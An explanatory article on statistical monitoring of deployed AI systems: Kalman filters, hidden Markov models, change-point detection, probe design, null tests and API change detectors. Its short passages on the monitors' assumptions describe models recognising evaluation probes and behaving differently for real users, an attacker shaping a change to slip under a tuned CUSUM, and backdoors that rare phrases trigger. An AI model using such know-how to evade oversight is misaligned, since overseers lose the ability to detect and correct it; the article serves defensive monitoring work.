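# Kalman filters, hidden Markov models and change-point detection for monitoring AI systems

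## Hidden states, noisy observations and the three methods

Kalman filters, hidden Markov models and change-point detectors are statistical methods that use successive noisy measurements to infer a system's condition when nobody can observe it directly. Navigators use such methods to locate a vehicle from imperfect sensor readings, and epidemiologists use them to notice an outbreak in daily case counts. Researchers now apply them to AI systems in everyday use, including models that estimate a patient's risk of illness and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software.

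Testing an AI system before release does not establish how it will behave afterwards. According to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), developers mostly run these tests under controlled conditions that leave out the variety of real use, and the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next. The study, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists two basic monitoring tasks among the unsolved problems: setting a baseline (the reference behaviour for comparing new measurements) and detecting drift away from it.

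### States and observations

Suppose an operator sends the same 200 test prompts, or probes, to a deployed system every day and counts the responses that pass an automatic check. On a normal day, each response has a 90% chance of passing. This true pass rate is the *state*, the condition the operator wants to know but cannot see. The day's score is the *observation*, a noisy measurement of the state. If the 200 responses are independent, the score averages 180 with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. Scores on normal days therefore usually fall between about 172 and 188, so a score of 173 could be due to a decline in the system or to chance alone.

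Some of this noise comes from the model itself. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives their rates as 2.8% and 7.0%.

A *state-space model* joins state and observation by a pair of rules. (A family of neural networks has the same name and is something else.) Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters*, write the rules in a general form which, without outside control inputs, comes to

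$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, v_t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t, w_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state on day $t$, $y_t$ is the observation, and $v_t$ and $w_t$ are random disturbances. The function $f$ describes how the state changes from day to day. For example, tomorrow's pass rate might be today's plus a small random step. The function $h$ describes how the state produces observations, so a pass rate of 0.9 yields a score near 180, with some random variation each day.

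### Predict, then reweight

A *filter* is a procedure that updates the estimate of the current state with each new observation. In its general form it holds a probability for every value the state might have, and each day it revises those probabilities in two steps. The first is a prediction, made before the new score arrives:

$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \int p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\, p(x_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})\, dx_{t-1}.$$

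In words: take yesterday's probabilities, based on all scores up to yesterday, and push each possible state forward by the rule of movement. Then the new score comes in, and the filter reweights the prediction:

$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x_t)\, p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1})}{p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})}.$$

States that make the new score likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. It also measures how likely today's score was under the model, given only the earlier scores. A long run of low values suggests that something is wrong with the model, whatever the estimate of the state.

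Suppose the state has only two values, a normal pass rate of 90% and a degraded one of 85%. A healthy system has a 1% chance of degrading each night, and a degraded one never recovers by itself. If the operator was sure yesterday that the system was healthy, the predicted probability that it is degraded today is 1%. Today's score is 172, which a healthy system could easily produce but which is about 4.6 times as likely at a pass rate of 85% as at 90%. Reweighting raises the probability of degradation from 1% to about 4%. A second 172 the next day raises it to 21%, and a third the day after raises it to 56%.

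The only information the calculation needs from the past is yesterday's probabilities, so the operator doesn't have to go back to the old scores. A live monitor can only filter, because it has no later scores. After an incident, an investigator can use later scores to estimate the state on the day in question more accurately than the filter did. Statisticians call this retrospective estimation *smoothing*.

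### How large, which mode, any change

The three methods suit different questions about the same series of scores.

The Kalman filter is the usual tool for estimating how large a quantity is now. It is the exact form of the recursion for a state that moves linearly with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. It corrects each prediction by a fraction, the *gain*, of the *innovation*, the difference between the actual and predicted observations. For the 200 probes, it would output a pass rate with a margin of error, perhaps 88% give or take a point. When its assumptions hold, the filter has the smallest possible mean squared error. Shlezinger and colleagues write that its performance and reliability drop considerably when the assumed model differs from the real system.

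An operator may care less about the exact rate than about whether the system is working normally, degraded, or refusing too many requests. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a state-space model whose state is one of a few such modes. *Hidden Markov Processes* (Ephraim and Merhav, 2002) defines it as a finite-state homogeneous Markov chain observed through a memoryless invariant channel. "Markov" means that the next mode depends only on the present one, and "homogeneous" means that the probabilities of switching stay the same over time. "Memoryless" means that each observation depends only on the current mode, and "invariant" means that this dependence also stays the same over time. The integral in the prediction step becomes a sum over modes, and the output is a probability for each mode, like the 56% above.

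Change-point detection addresses the narrower question of whether anything has changed at all. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic problem. Observations follow one distribution up to an unknown moment, the *change point*, and another after it. The detector must raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change without raising too many false alarms. Two numbers describe the detector's performance: the *false-alarm interval*, which is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay*, which is the time from a real change to the alarm. One can always shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. In a simulated series by Xie and colleagues, the mean rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation, too little to see in a plot. A detector called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations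 from a baseline, caught the shift 60 observations later. With half the alarm threshold, it would have caught the shift sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th observation.

The methods overlap. The two-mode calculation above is a small HMM. Because the system cannot leave the degraded mode, the calculation is also a change-point detector that the Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev proposed, which raises an alarm when the probability that a change has already happened crosses a threshold. In practice, the methods suit operators who want different outputs, and they require different amounts of prior knowledge about the problem the operator is looking for.

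The three methods developed separately, and change detection is the oldest. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces it to industrial quality control, where Walter Shewhart compared each new measurement with a fixed limit. In 1954 E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, which also uses past measurements and so catches smaller shifts. Kalman's *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960) presented the recursive solution now named after him, and the Apollo programme used an extended version to track its spacecraft on the way to the moon. Leonard Baum and his colleagues developed the theory of HMMs, beginning with Baum and Petrie's *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains* (1966). HMMs became famous through speech recognition. *An Introduction to the Application of the Theory of Probabilistic Functions* (1983) credits the idea of using them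 there to Baker and, independently, to a group at IBM.

### What changes in a deployed AI system

A good deal still changes in an AI system after its developer has finished training it, though what changes is less obvious than the position and velocity of a spacecraft.

A model can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name in the provider's API (the interface through which other software calls the model). The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds that a model may shift in mixed ways, inventing fewer facts but refusing more requests. A single pass rate could stay at 90% through such a change.

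The software around the model changes too. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text that precedes a user's request) to keep answers short. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

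In one of Anthropic's later evaluations, the April 16 instruction lowered scores by 3%. If that means three percentage points, the expected score on 200 daily probes would have fallen from 180 to 174, about one and a half standard deviations, which is unremarkable on a single day. Over the four days before Anthropic withdrew the instruction, the average score would have been nearly three standard errors below normal, and a method that accumulates evidence could have detected that. But the API was unaffected, so probes through it would have missed all three faults, and single-prompt probes through Claude Code would still have missed the idle-session bug.

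Memory is another source of change, and it can differ between users. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with no stored memories, neutral memories and biased memories, over five trials per condition. In every model tested, biased memories altered the settings that the agents passed to their software tools, even though the model and task stayed the same. Neutral memories altered few settings. Retrieval sources, the documents a system looks up before it answers, can also change. If someone uploads an outdated manual, the answers can get worse overnight. The tools, the users and their requests may change too.

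When the operator knows the date of an update, the two versions can be compared directly. *RADE* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of requests through both and measuring the share on which they choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or passing the matter to a human. A share above zero does not necessarily indicate a fault, since some changes are improvements. It may also reflect noise if the model's outcomes already vary between identical runs a few per cent of the time. The comparison also needs a "before" and an "after", which an outside operator often lacks. Sequential methods are most useful for unannounced changes.

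The fullest statement of the case for using them on language models comes from the statistician Yao Xie, who also co-wrote the 2021 survey of change detection. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the unit of analysis should be a whole history of interactions, since single answers are not independent draws. Each interaction consists of a prompt with its context, a response, and whatever feedback follows from a user or a tool. The feedback can enter the next prompt, so the distribution of each response depends on everything that came before. Xie then reduces every interaction to a score $Z_t$ for some property that matters, such as correctness or how often people have to correct the output, and defines the time of the alarm as

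$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}.$$

A change-point detector raises an alarm the first time a detection statistic $W_t$, computed from all scores so far, exceeds a threshold $b$. The operator sets $b$ to limit false alarms during a reference period. An alarm might lead to recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature.

Xie treats the textbook change, a clean switch from one distribution of scores to another, as only the simplest case. Xie considers a change in how scores depend on the past more relevant to language models, and adds that behaviour may keep shifting afterwards. This seems right, and it makes detection harder, because a detector built for independent scores can mistake ordinary dependence for a change. Xie's article is an invited discussion and reports no experiment, so it leaves open which scores work and how long the delays would be. The operator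 can avoid much of the dependence by sending each of the 200 probes in a fresh session, but the probes then don't measure behaviour in long conversations, where Kirgis and colleagues found their reversal.

### Four assumptions

In their standard forms, the methods rest on four assumptions.

1. The state moves by stable rules. The state itself may change, but the way it changes may not. In the two-mode example the chance of degradation was 1% every night, and that figure means little on the night a developer replaces the model, or in a system that learns from its users all the time.

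2. Observations depend only on the state. Given today's true pass rate, today's score should owe nothing to earlier scores or to what people did about them. Xie's feedback loops break this condition. So does a hospital where doctors treat the patients whom a risk model flags: the illness never comes, and the correct warning goes down as an error.

3. The noise is indifferent to the monitor. Rao and colleagues point to models that could tell when someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. If a system recognises the 200 probes, the score can stay at 180 while users get something worse. More probes of the same kind would not help, since the error does not average out.

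4. Nobody chooses the time or the form of a change with the detector in mind. On timing, the theory is stronger than one might expect. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, shows that two standard measures of delay, due to Shiryaev and Moshe Pollak, presuppose that the chance of a change at any moment does not depend on the observations so far. A third, by Gary Lorden, drops this condition and takes the worst case over every moment and every preceding history. For independent observations, CUSUM minimises Lorden's measure, so the guarantee covers even an attacker who watches the scores and strikes at the worst time. It does not cover an attacker who chooses the form of the change, because it takes the distribution after the change as given. Against a CUSUM tuned to a fall from 90% to 85%, such an attacker can settle for 88%, where the evidence that the detector adds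 up still points, on average, towards no change.

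## Turning an AI system's behaviour into measurements

In the example of 200 daily probes, the operator has already decided where to send the probes, what questions to use, how to mark the answers and how often to repeat the exercise. Each decision affects which changes can show up in the scores. Xie therefore argues that people should design validity and monitoring together. The operator first has to say which quantity matters, and a monitor can then check whether it stays stable.

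### Where the probes go

A model's name in an API may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time, or a dated snapshot, which should stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine had dated or versioned names and five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, but only two published a list of the snapshots behind their aliases. DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 through several versions of the model.

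Pinning a model snapshot removes one source of change, but the system prompt, safety filters and routing around the model can still change. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety documentation. Outside operators also have reason to read the contract before testing, because six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage independent tests.

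The same model can behave differently in a chat window and through the API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half went through ChatGPT's chat interface and half through the API names that OpenAI provides for evaluating the chat models. Graders marked every reply for behaviours such as pushing back, flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat window. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so an operator can't apply a standard correction to API results.

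### Fixed probes or live traffic

A change in the average score on a fixed set of prompts must come from the system, the marking or chance, but on live traffic it can also come from a change in what users ask. Suppose 80% of requests are easy, with a pass rate of 95%, and 20% are hard, with a pass rate of 70%. The overall pass rate is 90%. If the share of hard requests doubles, the overall rate falls to 85%, even though the model has not changed. An operator who scores live traffic therefore has to sort requests into types, then either track each type's pass rate separately or calculate the overall rate using a fixed weight for each type.

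Live traffic includes the long conversations, stored memories and uploaded documents that probes usually leave out. It would have included the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour. But scoring live traffic requires access to users' conversations, and most requests come without a correct answer to mark against. An outside auditor has only probes. Probes also become less representative as users' requests change, and a system may recognise them and behave differently. An operator who can use both methods can compare their scores. If the live score falls and the probe score doesn't, the first thing to check is the mix of requests, and the next is the parts of the product that the probes bypass.

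A single average over a varied set of probes can hide a large change in one area. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan, reports a trial run in which a model fine-tuned on harmful advice fell by 2.6 percentage points on an overall alignment score, which was within the noise. On questions about the model's self-interest alone, it fell by about 18 points. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that tests aimed at specific risks can uncover failures that don't show up in overall scores. However, scoring each area separately makes the scores noisier and creates more chances of a false alarm. If the 200 probes cover five areas with 40 each, every area's daily score has a standard deviation of 4.7 points instead of 2.1, and the operator has five series to watch.

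### What to score

The choice of score depends largely on what the operator can get at.

| Score | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | The correct answer or the eventual outcome | Outcomes can come late or never, as they often do in hospitals |
| Judge model's ratings | The text of the answers | A change in the judge looks like a change in the system |
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them | They show a change, but not whether it matters |
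| Action logs | Records of an agent's tool calls | Harm can occur without an unusual action |
| Internal activations | The model's weights | Harmless training can move them too |

Even when the labels are correct, a measured change in accuracy can depend on the mix of test questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. Half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. It would therefore have scored close to 100% on composites alone and close to zero on primes alone.

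The marking rule mattered just as much for programming. The share of GPT-4's solutions that ran and passed their tests as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. The update therefore caused a serious fault for companies that fed the output straight into other software, even though it improved the code for people who copied it by hand. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12% of its answers changed, because corrected answers partly offset new mistakes. Operators should therefore keep the answers as well as the pass rate.

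A judge model can mark open-ended answers that have no answer key. It needn't be right every time, because a constant bias cancels when the same judge marks the answers before and after a change. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the two human graders' ratings of individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human. For a monitor, consistency matters more than accuracy. Kaplan had a judge label 600 answers twice and got the same label 98.5% of the time. However, the judge may itself be called through an alias, in which case the model behind it can change. Operators can avoid this by hosting the judge themselves, and if they store the answers, a new judge can re-mark the old ones.

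Action logs work well for monitoring agents because software can count tool calls and compare their settings without a judge. For example, a log would record the altered tool settings in the memory experiment described earlier, but someone reading only the final answer might miss them.

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, can change when its answers do not. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers on self-interest matched those of a version trained only on correct advice, to within the noise. An internal measure of power-seeking, however, had already moved 71% of the way to its value in a version trained only on harmful advice. This measure is good at detecting change but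 a poor guide to whether the change is bad, because training on correct advice had moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often, so an outsider without the weights could have found most of this drift by sending the probes with reasoning off as well as on.

### How much the score moves when nothing has changed

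If prompt $i$ passes with probability $p_i$ and the responses are independent, the standard deviation of the daily pass rate over $n$ fixed prompts is

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

When each of the 200 prompts passes nine times in ten, the standard deviation of the pass rate is 2.1 percentage points. Real prompts are rarely so alike. Suppose 170 of them always pass and the other 30 pass one time in three. The mean is still 90%, but the 170 reliable prompts add no noise, so the standard deviation drops to 1.3 points. A limit three standard deviations below the mean would then be 86.1%. An operator who assumed 2.1 points would set the limit at 83.6% and miss some falls that the higher limit would catch. If the operator instead draws 200 new prompts a day from a large pool with the same proportions, the standard deviation returns to 2.1 points, because the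 number of difficult prompts now varies from day to day.

Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one. Kaplan worded each of 30 questions six ways, for 180 probes, but treated the question as the independent unit. In his data, the correlation between wordings of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

The formula also leaves out disturbances that affect a whole run at once. A model's output can vary with server load and hardware even at a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words. Kaplan found that scores for one unchanged model differed by up to about three points between server instances, a difference that could not have been predicted from the pass rate.

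An operator therefore needs a *null test*, which runs the same probes repeatedly on an unchanged model and measures how much the scores vary. The repeat runs by Chen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, were a simple null test. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of opinion-survey questions between March and June, far more than when the team ran a single version twice, so chance could explain only a small part of the shift. Kaplan had 40 model versions answer every self-interest probe twice. The two scores typically differed by about three points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

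When a model is served through an API, nobody outside the provider can be certain that it stayed the same during the null test. Two back-to-back runs probably use the same model, but they capture only short-term noise. An operator can also host a small open model, keep it unchanged and send it the same probes every day. If both models' scores move, the cause is probably the judge or the monitoring software.

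Shared disturbances also affect how often to sample. Suppose they add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points to every run's score. A run of 200 independent probes then has a total standard deviation of 2.6 points. Sending 2,000 probes in one run reduces this only to 1.6, but averaging ten separate runs of 200 reduces it to 0.8, provided the disturbances differ from run to run. Spreading probes out also reveals large faults sooner, and varying the hour helps to catch faults that occur only when servers are busy. Brief or partial faults remain hard to detect. An infrastructure bug at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak. If such a bug lowered the pass rate on affected requests by 20 points, the overall score would fall by only about three points.

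### Detecting silent changes through an API

The cheapest methods ignore whether an answer is any good. Before a language model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, so the method averages them over a group of requests before comparing two dates:

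$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|.$$

$\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ on the two dates, and $m$ is the number of distinct tokens returned. To judge whether $S$ is large, the method shuffles the requests between the two dates many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an $S$ at least as high.

The team tested the log-probability method on 290 altered versions of five open models. Its accuracy was 0.915, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. A set of algebra questions reached 0.878, and an existing method that compares whole responses reached 0.670. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the whole-response method. The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. OpenRouter is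 a service that connects users to many providers, and only 23% of the endpoints (separately hosted copies of a model) that answered there returned log-probabilities.

A second method needs only the output tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the model's raw scores for the two are $z_1$ and $z_2$, and no other token comes close, the probability of the first at temperature $T$ is

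$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}}.$$

When a model chooses between two tokens with equal scores, each has a 50% probability. Suppose a small update to the model opens a gap of 0.01 between the scores. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises to only 50.25%, and an operator would need about 300,000 samples to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises above 99.99%, and a few samples are enough. Where one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature makes the update harder to detect, because the model gives the same answer before and after it.

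Such prompts were easy to find. The team sent short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. With up to 2,000 candidate prompts per endpoint, 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one. On altered open models, five prompts with three samples each reached an accuracy of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only output tokens reached 0.88 at $67. The tied prompts are specific to one model, so after a real change the operator may have to search for new ones.

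Both methods respond to almost any change in the system, including a harmless change of hardware. They are useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test, but their results alone are a poor basis for telling users that the system has become worse.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, measure a chosen behaviour and let the operator decide how much change to tolerate. The test sends each prompt to the old and new versions and scores both answers between 0 and 1 for, say, toxicity. It keeps a running total $W$, which starts at 1 and changes with every prompt:

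$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The scores of the old and new versions are $b_t$ and $b'_t$, and the tolerance is $\varepsilon$. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network trained, using only earlier prompts, to make the fraction large whenever the two versions differ. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the chance that $W$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. The operator can therefore safely stop as soon as $W$ reaches 20.

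The team fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. When the team compared each original with itself, fewer than 5% of runs raised an alarm. The test requires the old version or enough of its stored answers, and it would probably miss a backdoor that only a rare phrase activates.

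Kaplan's instrument gives the smallest change that a set of probes would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. A report of "no change" means little without this figure. For self-interest, it was about three points when the model reasoned first and between 6.5 and 11 points in the other comparisons. By the same rule, comparing two days with 200 independent probes each can reliably detect only changes of about eight points or more.

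### From two dates to a series

Most of these methods compare two versions or two dates. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, reported a reversal in ChatGPT-5. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark had recorded about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour on the same 14 scenarios. In October the imbalance was of similar size in the other direction. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a change in the grading is unlikely to explain the reversal. But they tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that OpenAI was free to update, and measurements from two dates can't show whether the behaviour changed all at once or in several steps.

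Testing a system on more dates narrows down when its behaviour changed. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) scored ChatGPT month by month. Its reading-comprehension score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Across tasks, the clearest changes came between March and April and between June and July, which suggested two updates, though monthly scores can date a change only to within a month.

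Repeating a two-date test every day makes false alarms likely. If the days are independent, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one alarm in 30 days on an unchanged system. If the test is run hourly, it will raise more than one false alarm a day on average. Monitoring a series requires a rule that accounts for repeated testing, and the prompts, settings and judge must stay the same throughout.

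In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues sampled 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and compared each day's 24 samples with the previous 24. They flagged a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This very strict rule produced 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. The providers who replied would not discuss them, so nobody knows how many were real. Comparing neighbouring days can also miss a slow decline, which affects both days almost equally. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement.

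The later study with tied prompts checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days, which excludes brief flukes but delays detection. It found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an LLM endpoint 800 short requests every few hours, compares the distribution of the responses with a fixed baseline and adds the result to the evidence so far. When the evidence crosses a threshold, the monitor records a change and adopts the latest responses as the new baseline. In controlled tests with hourly measurements, it detected a switch of model, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next measurement. It took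 18 measurements to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, so a single comparison would most likely have missed it.

A fixed baseline has to be accurate because its error affects every later comparison. If the system happened to score 183 out of 200 on the probes on the baseline day, it could remain unchanged and still score 1.5 percentage points below the baseline on an average day. A method that adds up shortfalls would then eventually raise a false alarm. Averaging 30 days of scores reduces the baseline's standard deviation from 2.1 percentage points to 0.4, provided the system doesn't change during that time.

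In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several providers of the open model Kimi K2. They detected no changes at the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, but at another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every measurement triggered an alarm and a new baseline. An operator who depends on an endpoint like DeepInfra's learns little from another alarm and would be better served by a running estimate of its current pass rate.

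## Tracking a slowly moving rate with a Kalman filter

The score from the latest 200 probes has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so it is too noisy to use alone as a running estimate of the pass rate. An average over the past month is less noisy, but it includes days when the true rate was different. A Kalman filter balances these two problems by averaging scores over time with more weight on recent ones. It calculates the weights from how far the true rate moves in a day and how noisy each score is.

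The true rate can move slowly when users' requests, agents' memories or retrieval sources change, or when a provider moves users to a new version a few per cent at a time.

### The equations for a wandering level

Let $x_t$ be the true pass rate on day $t$ and $y_t$ the day's score, both in percentage points. The simplest model is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + w_t.$$

The daily movement $v_t$ and the observation noise $w_t$ are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and variances $q$ and $r$ respectively. If the daily movement has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, then $q = 0.25$ and $r = 4.41$.

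The filter carries two numbers from one day to the next, an estimate $m_t$ of the pass rate and the variance $P_t$ of that estimate. The model favours neither a rise nor a fall, so the prediction for day $t$ is yesterday's estimate, $m_{t-1}$. Its variance grows, because the rate may have moved overnight:

$$\bar P_t = P_{t-1} + q.$$

When the score arrives, the filter computes the innovation $e_t$ and the variance $S_t$ that an innovation should have:

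$$e_t = y_t - m_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \bar P_t + r.$$

The innovation combines the error in the prediction with the noise in the score, so its variance is the sum of the two. The gain $K_t$ is the prediction's share of that sum:

$$K_t = \frac{\bar P_t}{S_t}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + K_t e_t, \qquad P_t = (1 - K_t)\,\bar P_t.$$

If the prediction is very uncertain, the gain is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the new score. If the score is very noisy, the gain is close to 0 and the estimate barely moves. The filter only needs to track a mean and a variance, because combining a Gaussian prediction with a Gaussian score gives another Gaussian, which those two numbers describe completely. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (Shlezinger and Eldar, 2023) uses this fact to derive the equations for any number of quantities.

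Suppose the operator starts with no idea of the pass rate. The first gain is then close to 1, the second is 0.51 and the third 0.36. By the ninth day the gain is within 0.01 of its final value. That value follows from setting today's variance equal to yesterday's, which gives

$$\bar P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2} \approx 1.18, \qquad K = \frac{1.18}{1.18 + 4.41} \approx 0.21.$$

The estimate then has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point, less than half that of a single day's score. Each day's update is

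$$m_t = 0.79\,m_{t-1} + 0.21\,y_t.$$

For regular daily scores, the Kalman filter produces the same estimate as exponential smoothing, a forecasting method simple enough for one spreadsheet formula. Today's score has a weight of 21%, yesterday's 17% and the one before that 13%, and the weight halves about every three days. The Kalman filter adds a reason for choosing 0.21, a margin of error, and a way to handle irregular data.

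### A sudden drop

Suppose the pass rate falls overnight from 90% to 84% and stays there. If the estimate was 90%, the first innovation after the drop averages −6 points. Its predicted standard deviation is √5.59, or about 2.4 points, so an innovation of −6 is about 2.5 standard deviations below zero. If the pass rate had not changed, an innovation that low would occur about twice a year.

On the first day of the drop, the estimate moves only to 88.7%. Each day the filter closes 21% of the remaining gap between the estimate and the true rate, so after five days 0.79⁵, or about 31%, of the gap remains and the estimate is about 85.8%. The innovations shrink as the gap closes, and by the fifth day they average only about one standard deviation below zero. A rule that raises an alarm when a single innovation is at least three standard deviations below zero would detect the drop on its first day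 about one time in three, and would be less likely to detect it on each later day.

The margin of error doesn't widen during this time, because the equations for $\bar P_t$, $S_t$ and $K_t$ don't contain the scores. The filter's standard deviation stays at 1.0 point even on the first day, when its estimate is 4.7 points too high. Under the assumed model, an overnight fall of six points is 12 standard deviations, so the filter treats most of the drop as noise. It would give a corrupted measurement the same 21% weight as a genuine one.

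### Setting the two noise levels

The gain depends only on the ratio of $q$ to $r$. With observation noise of 2.1 points, the assumed daily movement has these effects:

| Assumed daily movement (points) | Gain | Standard deviation of the estimate (points) | Share of a sudden drop closed in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.211 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 0.376 | 1.3 | 91% |

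The operator can measure the observation noise with a null test. The daily movement is harder to measure because nobody sees the true rate. The usual approach is to choose the values that make the past scores most likely. The logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\ln L(q, r) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left[\ln(2\pi S_t) + \frac{e_t^2}{S_t}\right].$$

The first term penalises predictions so vague that any score would fit them, and the second penalises innovations that are large compared with their predicted size. A computer runs the filter over the past scores with many values of $q$ and $r$ and keeps the pair with the highest total.

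$q$ is hard to estimate from a short history. In the example, the difference between two successive scores has a variance of $q + 2r$, or 9.07, and the true movement contributes only 0.25 of that. With 30 days of scores, the standard error of the fitted gain is about 0.11, half the gain. A year of scores reduces it to about 0.03. It therefore makes sense to fix $r$ from the null test and fit only $q$. The operator should also leave known incidents out of the history, because a sudden fault would raise the fitted $q$. The filter would then follow the next fault more closely and make it look less unusual.

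A moderate error in $q$ affects the margin of error more than the estimate. Suppose the rate really moves by one point a day but the operator assumes 0.5. The estimate's actual standard deviation is 1.5 points, not much worse than the 1.3 possible with the best gain. But the filter still reports a standard deviation of 1.0, so its margin of error is too narrow.

### Trends, missing days and pass counts

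If the pass rate falls steadily by 0.1 points a day, the estimate settles about 0.4 points too high. The innovations average only half a point below zero, so a moving estimate can hide a slow decline. One remedy is to give the state a second entry, a slope, which the filter adds to the level each day. The model then uses matrices:

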